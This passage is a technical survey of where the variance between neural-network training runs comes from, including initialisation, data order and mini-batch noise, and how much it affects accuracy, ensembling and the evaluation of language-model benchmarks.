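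Suppose we train a model for every combination of $k_P$ initialisations and $k_D$ independent training sets, and average all the predictions. This divides the variance from initialisation alone by $k_P$, the variance from sampling alone by $k_D$, and the interaction by $k_Pk_D$. Averaging over all possible initialisations, or over all possible training sets, would remove the interaction, and with it the peak. Averaging over ten initialisations divides the interaction by ten, but the interaction still diverges at $h=n$ if the fit has no penalty.

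Adlam and Pennington show that, for a fixed number of models, the best ratio $k_D/k_P$ is the sampling variance divided by the initialisation variance. In the example, the ratio is about 0.2 at a width of $1.1n$ and about 24 at a width of $100n$. Narrow models benefit more from extra initialisations and wide ones from extra training sets, though independent training sets are usually much harder to obtain.

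These formulas leave out mini-batch noise, but those for an unpenalised, overparameterised model also describe SGD started from zero and run to an exact fit. Because the model is linear in its trained weights, SGD then reaches the minimum-norm solution whatever the order of the data.

### Random features trained by one pass of SGD

Gradient noise does affect a random-feature model when training stops before an exact fit. Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021), in *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, analyse SGD that uses each example once, in batches of one, and returns the average of the weights over training. With a constant step size and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, they bound the variance from label noise by a constant times

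$$\sigma^2\,\frac hn\quad\text{if }h\le n,\qquad \sigma^2\left(1+\frac1n+\frac nh\right)\quad\text{if }h>n.$$

The bound rises until the width $h$ reaches the number of examples $n$, then falls towards a level determined by the label noise. It stays finite at $h=n$, unlike the variance of the exact unpenalised solution. One pass with averaging acts as regularisation, so the weights do not have to become huge to fit the last few examples.

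Liu and colleagues use "bias" to mean the error that remains after averaging over label noise alone, so it still includes variation from the random features, the inputs and the order in which SGD sees them. They prove that this error is at most of order $1/n$ with a constant step size if the best function the model can represent has a bounded norm. Their analysis includes gradient noise but cannot separate its contribution to the variance, because in a single pass the same random draws of examples determine both the training sample and the mini-batches.

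They conclude that the error of SGD with a constant step size converges no more slowly than that of the minimum-norm solution. SGD's error can still be larger by a constant factor, because the result covers only the rate. In an experiment on 600 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7, averaged SGD had a slightly higher test error than the minimum-norm solution, and both error curves peaked where the model first had enough features to fit the data.

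That experiment is weak evidence about the peak under SGD. Liu and colleagues started SGD from the minimum-norm solution plus random noise, because a single pass was too short to reach that solution from an ordinary start. The peak in the SGD curve may therefore come from the starting point. The experiment also used a step size that shrank during training, while the comparison of rates used a constant one.

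### The starting function and the random kernel

When all layers train in the lazy regime, initialisation affects the trained predictor through both the starting function $f_0$ and the neural tangent kernel $K$. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) separate these two effects in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

Write $Q=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$ for the weights with which the training labels enter the prediction, and let $\bar Q$ be the same expression with the kernel replaced by its average over initialisations. Then

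$$f(x)=\underbrace{f_0(x)+\bar Q\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big)}_{\text{random starting function}}+\underbrace{(Q-\bar Q)\big(y-f_0(X)\big)}_{\text{random kernel}} .$$

The kernel sums contributions from many hidden units. As the width grows, these random contributions average out, and $Q$ differs from $\bar Q$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt h$. Squaring gives a variance of order $1/h$. The first part behaves differently, because the variance of $f_0(x)$ does not go to zero under this scaling. The variance across initialisations is therefore approximately

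$$V_{\text{start}}(x)+\frac{V_{\text{kernel}}(x)}{h},$$

where $V_{\text{kernel}}$ also includes the terms that combine both kinds of randomness. Making the network wider removes the second term but leaves the first.

Subtracting $f_0$ from the output removes the first term as well, leaving only the variation of $Q$ multiplied by the labels. Neal and colleagues did not subtract it, yet their networks' variance between seeds fell with width, possibly because the features changed during training and the final outputs became much larger than $f_0$. The starting functions may also have been too small for the remaining variance to be noticeable.

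Kobayashi and colleagues derive the $1/h$ terms for networks with one hidden layer and extend them to deeper networks by an informal argument. In ensembles of 100 linearised networks on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the terms followed the predicted scaling at several depths. The formula excludes rare initialisations for which the kernel matrix is almost singular, because they make the exact variance of the linearised model infinite. To apply the result to ordinary nonlinear training, they also assume that the kernel changes by only order $1/h$ during training. Experiments supported this assumption, but no one had proved it. These results are all for gradient flow, which has no mini-batch noise.

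### How feature learning changes the variance

The variance left by the starting function depends on how the output is scaled. In the lazy analysis, the network divides the sum over its hidden units by $\sqrt h$. The mean-field scaling divides it by $h$ and compensates with larger steps, so the features keep changing however wide the network is. Under this scaling, the initial output is an average of $h$ random mean-zero terms, so its variance is of order $1/h$.

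Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, show that under this scaling the whole variance across initialisations is, to a first approximation, of order $1/h$. They checked the theory with 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. The variance of the prediction for that example first rose, then fell to zero as the networks fitted it. For a different input, the variance settled at a positive value, which was lower when the features changed more.

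The two-weight network roughly illustrates how feature learning can make runs more alike. For input 1, its kernel is $u^2+v^2$, so starting weights of $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$ give kernels of 4 and 1. In the lazy regime the kernels would stay fixed, but gradient flow on the label 1 changes them to about 4.47 and 2.24. The ratio between them falls from 4 to 2 because the smaller kernel must grow proportionally more to fit the label.

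The benefit is less consistent in deep networks. In a four-layer linear network, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, even though the final kernel varied less relative to its mean. Variation in the kernels also accumulated from layer to layer.

Whether a network counts as wide depends on how many examples it is trained on. In two-layer linear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the total variance of the predictions on the training inputs during training is of order $n/h$, the ratio of training examples to hidden units. This approximation becomes inaccurate when $n$ is comparable to $h$. The variance in the random-feature example also depends on this ratio, so a network that is wide for 1,000 examples may be narrow for a million.

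Comparisons between widths also need to allow for training speed. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight six-layer convolutional networks at each width on CIFAR-10. The wider networks had higher variance at a given time because they learned faster, but consistently lower variance at equal ensemble training accuracy. The theory behind these results uses full-batch gradient flow or gradient descent, so the predicted variance comes only from initialisation.

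### Gradient noise in wide networks

A formula from June 2026 includes mini-batch noise. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks under the mean-field scaling, trained by SGD on new examples at every step. For batches of size $b$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\approx\frac1h\left(V_0(x)+\frac{\alpha^2}{b}\,I(x)\right).$$

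Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. To compute $V_0$ and $I$, one solves an equation backwards in time. Its solution gives the contribution that a hidden unit with given weights at a given time makes to the final prediction, including its influence on how the other units train. $V_0$ is the variance of that contribution over random starting weights. $I$ measures the effect of gradient noise by summing, over training, the variance across random examples of one update's effect on the final prediction.

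At this order the two terms add, with no interaction between initialisation and gradient noise. Summers and Dinneen measured the opposite in deep image classifiers, where almost all the variance came from interactions. In a very wide two-layer network, random deviations from the average training path stay small over a fixed training time, and their effects combine almost linearly. The one-bit experiments suggest that the classifiers amplified small differences far too much for their effects to combine this way.

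The factor $1/h$ in front of the gradient-noise term comes from the size and number of SGD steps. Each step moves a hidden unit by $\alpha/h$ times its own gradient, and training takes a number of steps proportional to $h$, so a network twice as wide takes twice as many steps, each half as large. Independent noise over about $h$ steps of size $1/h$ adds up to a variance of order $h\cdot1/h^2=1/h$. The noise would average out in the same way in a network of fixed width with a smaller step size.

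Width alone does not shrink prediction variance, because all the hidden units are trained on the same mini-batch. An unusual batch changes their weights in a coordinated way, so adding more units does not average out the change. If each unit's step size stays fixed as the network grows, part of the gradient noise should therefore remain at infinite width. Narrow networks may still be affected more, since Bordelon and Pehlevan cite studies in which narrower networks were more sensitive to SGD noise.

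Descours and colleagues tested the formula by training 20,000 networks of width 2,000 to learn $x^3$ from noisy examples, using batches of 20. The predicted variance agreed well with the measured variance across the range of inputs. The test used only one input dimension, and the theory does not cover repeated passes over a fixed dataset, where gradient noise can fade as the network fits the labels.

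### Larger networks trained by SGD

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) had already trained much larger networks with a generalisation of the mean-field scaling. On fresh data, networks of different widths had nearly the same loss curves and gave similar predictions for individual inputs once they were wide enough. A width of 128 channels was enough for one pass over CIFAR-5m, while language models on the WikiText-103 dataset needed a width of about 4,000. Harder tasks and longer training required wider networks.

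Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even the loss fluctuations caused by individual batches were similar across widths. This fits the expectation that some gradient noise remains in very wide networks when the step size does not shrink with width.

The variance across initialisations was inversely proportional to width, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed it. But an average of many narrow networks still had a higher loss than a single wide one. Narrow networks therefore also differ from wide ones in their average prediction, and on harder tasks this difference was a larger problem than the variance.

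Vyas and colleagues also trained on repeated data, using 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. On test images, both the variance across initialisations and the gap between the average prediction and its wide-network limit approached zero as width increased. On the training images, neither approached zero even at the largest widths they tried, although the errors there were already very small.

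## Do differences between runs affect accuracy?

Networks from different runs usually get different test examples wrong, but have nearly the same accuracy on new data of the same kind. Their accuracy on new data can differ more when training is unstable or too short, or when the test data differ from the training data.

The disagreement rate compares two runs input by input. Test-set accuracy is one run's score on a fixed, finite set of examples, and accuracy on the distribution is the score that run would get on unlimited examples from the same source.

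Two runs can disagree often and still have similar accuracy. Pairs of Jordan's 128-epoch CIFAR-10 classifiers, for example, disagreed on about 519 of the 10,000 test images. When exactly one of two runs is right, each is equally likely to be the right one. If these outcomes are independent across images, the difference in the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{519}\approx23$ images, or 0.23 percentage points.

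### Are lucky runs better?

In 2023, Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for several training lengths, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 epochs, the average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

To test whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the test set into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training many times and keeping the best run would therefore have improved accuracy on new images by almost nothing. But after short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

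### Estimating accuracy on the distribution

For a given run, let $e_i$ be 1 if the network gets test example $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Its test error is $\mathrm{err}_S=\frac1n\sum_ie_i$, and the variance of this error across runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(e_i)+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j).$$

If errors on different examples are independent, only the first sum remains. A run that is truly better than others tends to be right on many examples at once, which makes the covariances positive. Jordan proves that the average covariance between pairs of test examples is an unbiased estimate of the variance in error on the distribution. It equals

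$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)-\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\mathrm{Var}(e_i)\right].$$

After 64 epochs, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across runs, compared with the 0.145 points expected if errors were independent. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy on the underlying data distribution is therefore about $\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx0.034$ points, or 0.033 from the unrounded figures.

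Errors were also close to independent for individual pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of runs classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of the 50 million pairs differed from the predicted value by more than two percentage points. But covariances too small to notice in any one pair could still add up across all of them, so the estimator is a better test.

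The estimator needs many runs because real differences between runs account for only about 5% of the variance in test accuracy after 64 epochs. If accuracies are roughly normal, a variance estimated from 60,000 runs has a standard error of 0.6% of its value. With 100 runs, the standard error is 14%, which would hide the effect.

### When runs really differ

The same method shows large differences in some other cases:

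| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation on the distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the last two rows, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences that paraphrase each other. Choosing the best of several runs makes sense for BERT-Large, whose runs really do differ in accuracy, but for BERT-Base, the top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

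The runs also differ in accuracy on shifted test data. For the 1,000 ImageNet networks in the table, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, a new test set meant to resemble the original. It was 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and about 0.18 on two other shifted datasets. No run was best on every dataset, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, another of the shifted datasets.

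Linear regression suggests a reason. Training does not determine the null-space part of the weights. If all the shifted inputs have a large component along the same null-space direction, a run's weight in that direction affects all of their predictions at once, so the errors are no longer independent. Jordan cites a 2024 analysis of logistic regression that reaches a similar conclusion.

Differences between runs had a much larger effect on accuracy in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model on 460 hours of clean English speech from the LibriSpeech dataset, using six seeds. The share of words the model got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on the Common Voice dataset. The seed with the best result on LibriSpeech had the worst result on Common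 Voice.

Every run began from the same trained weights, so initialisation cannot explain the spread. When Ginjala and colleagues turned off dropout, four measures of inequality between groups of speakers kept 78 to 96% of their standard deviation. This suggests that the remaining spread came from data order, and therefore gradient noise, although they did not control GPU rounding.

A small test set does not explain the spread between seeds either. Increasing the number of recordings used to compare accents from 2,333 to 8,998 only reduced the standard deviation of one inequality measure across seeds from 1.27 to 1.22. If errors on different recordings were independent, it would have roughly halved. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced most of the differences between seeds but did not remove them.

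### When does stronger noise make runs unequal?

Jordan also trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks at each step size, doubling from about 0.001 to 4. A step size of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy. Raising it to 1.0 increased the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of accuracy on the underlying distribution grew fivefold. Its standard deviation rose from about 0.03 to 0.07 points, which is still small.

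Average accuracy began to fall at the same point. Jordan conjectures that the best step size is generally the largest one that does not create significant differences in accuracy on the distribution.

Doubling the step size at a fixed batch size doubles the effective temperature $\eta/b$. One interpretation is that gradient noise up to some level only changes which images a network gets wrong, while stronger noise makes some runs reach worse solutions. But doubling the step size also halves the sharpness at which full-batch training becomes unstable, and it makes weight decay act faster. Either change could make the runs differ in accuracy, even without stronger noise.

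Halving the batch size instead would give the same $\eta/b$ without changing the full-batch stability limit. If accuracy on the distribution then varied just as much, noise would be the more likely cause. This comparison would be imperfect, because smaller batches can make SGD unstable at a lower sharpness. For BERT-Large, instability looks like the better explanation. Jordan cites a 2020 study that recommends raising the step size gradually at the start and training for longer with smaller steps.

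### Calibration and the variance of test scores

If nearly all runs are equally good, their test scores vary only because the test set is finite. For two classes, the size of this variation follows from class-wise calibration. Runs are class-wise calibrated if, among the inputs that a fraction $q$ of runs assign to a class, a fraction $q$ really belong to it. For example, 70% of the images that 70% of runs label as cats must be cats.

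Whichever of the two classes is correct, the variance of $e_i$ across runs is $q(1-q)$. Under calibration, the first class is correct with probability $q$, in which case a run is wrong with probability $1-q$. The second is correct with probability $1-q$, in which case a run is wrong with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore $2q(1-q)$, twice the variance. Averaging over inputs and dividing by $n$ gives Jordan's formula for runs with equal accuracy on the distribution:

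$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)\approx\frac{\mathrm{err}}{2n}.$$

With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test examples, the variance is $0.05/20{,}000$, so the standard deviation is 0.16 points. The usual binomial formula gives 0.22, which is too high because some examples are harder than others. Jordan tested the new formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks. With $k$ classes, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least $\mathrm{err}/(nk)$.

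### Estimating test error without labels

Two runs disagree on an input with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is also the expected error under calibration. The disagreement rate between two runs can therefore estimate their test error without labels. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) prove this for any number of classes under a weaker condition, that calibration holds on average over the classes. They also prove that the expected disagreement and the expected error differ by at most the calibration error, which measures how far the runs depart from this condition.

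Their results for ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are close to the prediction:

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initialisation | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Initialisation only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

Disagreement underestimates the error when all runs use the same training images, probably because the runs then share some mistakes. A mistake that every run makes adds to the error but not to the disagreement. Linear regression trained from zero weights to an exact fit is an extreme case, where the disagreement is zero however bad the predictions are. SGD does not guarantee calibration, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why it roughly holds for their networks.

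Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular, because checking calibration on a new dataset requires the labels the method is supposed to replace. They also found that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when the test data resemble the training data.

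Disagreement can still help rank models even when it gives the wrong error rate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found poor calibration on two shifted image datasets, but the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.93 on one and 0.98 on the other.

### Averaging predictions over runs

Averaging the predictions of several runs removes variance that choosing the best run cannot. Let $f$ be one run's prediction for an input with label $y$, and let $V$ be the prediction variance. The expected squared error of an average over $K$ independent runs is

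$$(\mathbb{E}f-y)^2+\frac VK.$$

Averaging removes the second term as $K$ grows and leaves the first.

Averaging can also improve classification when no run is better than another. For example, if 70% of calibrated runs label each image in a set as a cat and the rest label it as a dog, then 70% of those images are cats. A single run is right with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, while a majority vote of many runs is right with probability 0.7.

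The accuracy gained by averaging runs depends on how the runs vary. Jordan reduced the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 87.5% in two ways, by removing data augmentation and by removing 80% of the training images. The variance of test accuracy was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. Averaging many runs raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation and to 89.8% with fewer images.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) averaged the outputs of $K$ language models, each with 300 million parameters and trained on the same 200 million tokens. The excess loss above a fitted limit of 3.34 fell roughly like $1/K$, as the formula for squared error would suggest. Averaging three models was enough to beat the estimated loss of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. Doubling the number of epochs and halving the weight decay lowered the limit to 3.27. These settings make each model overfit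 more, but averaging removes part of the resulting error.

Most of this benefit remains when the models differ only in initialisation, or when they start from identical weights and differ only in data order, which changes their mini-batches.

Averaging the weights of these models instead of their outputs gave nearly random performance on benchmarks. Training a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate the averaged outputs of eight models kept 83% of the improvement.

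### Seed noise in language-model evaluation

Language models can also give different answers while having similar accuracy. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed in both initialisation and data order. Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only two runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had spikes in their training loss.

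Other models show larger differences. In experiments with eight seeds, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models shifted by 2 to 4% even when the data order was fixed. But many benchmarks are small, and with 1,000 questions, independent errors alone can produce a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 points. Two equally good models can therefore easily differ by 2 points, so these shifts do not by themselves show that some runs produced better models.

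Independent errors are a less likely explanation for the results in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where the variation between runs on a 1,000-question benchmark was about twice the usual sampling error of ±3.4 points. The seed determined both the data order and the initialisation of the small matrices that fine-tuning added to the model.

Some abilities differ between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different seeds often fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly could not. As with the drawings and the speech recordings, the test inputs differed from the training data.

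Training large models repeatedly to measure seed noise usually takes too much compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that needs less, training 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more noise from either source also fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order). One run is therefore enough to identify the noisy benchmarks, though this correlation does not mean that the different kinds of noise are equally large.

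Heineman and colleagues then divided the spread of scores across models by this fluctuation. The ratio explained 63% of the variation in how reliably small models predicted which training dataset would work better for larger ones. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation alone was a good predictor.

Seed noise also matters less for some comparisons than for others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a three-billion-parameter model ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 over three seeds. An extra training stage raised the score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, well above the 0.5-point difference between seeds. On a grammar benchmark, the baseline varied by 1.6 points and the extra stage changed the score by −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.
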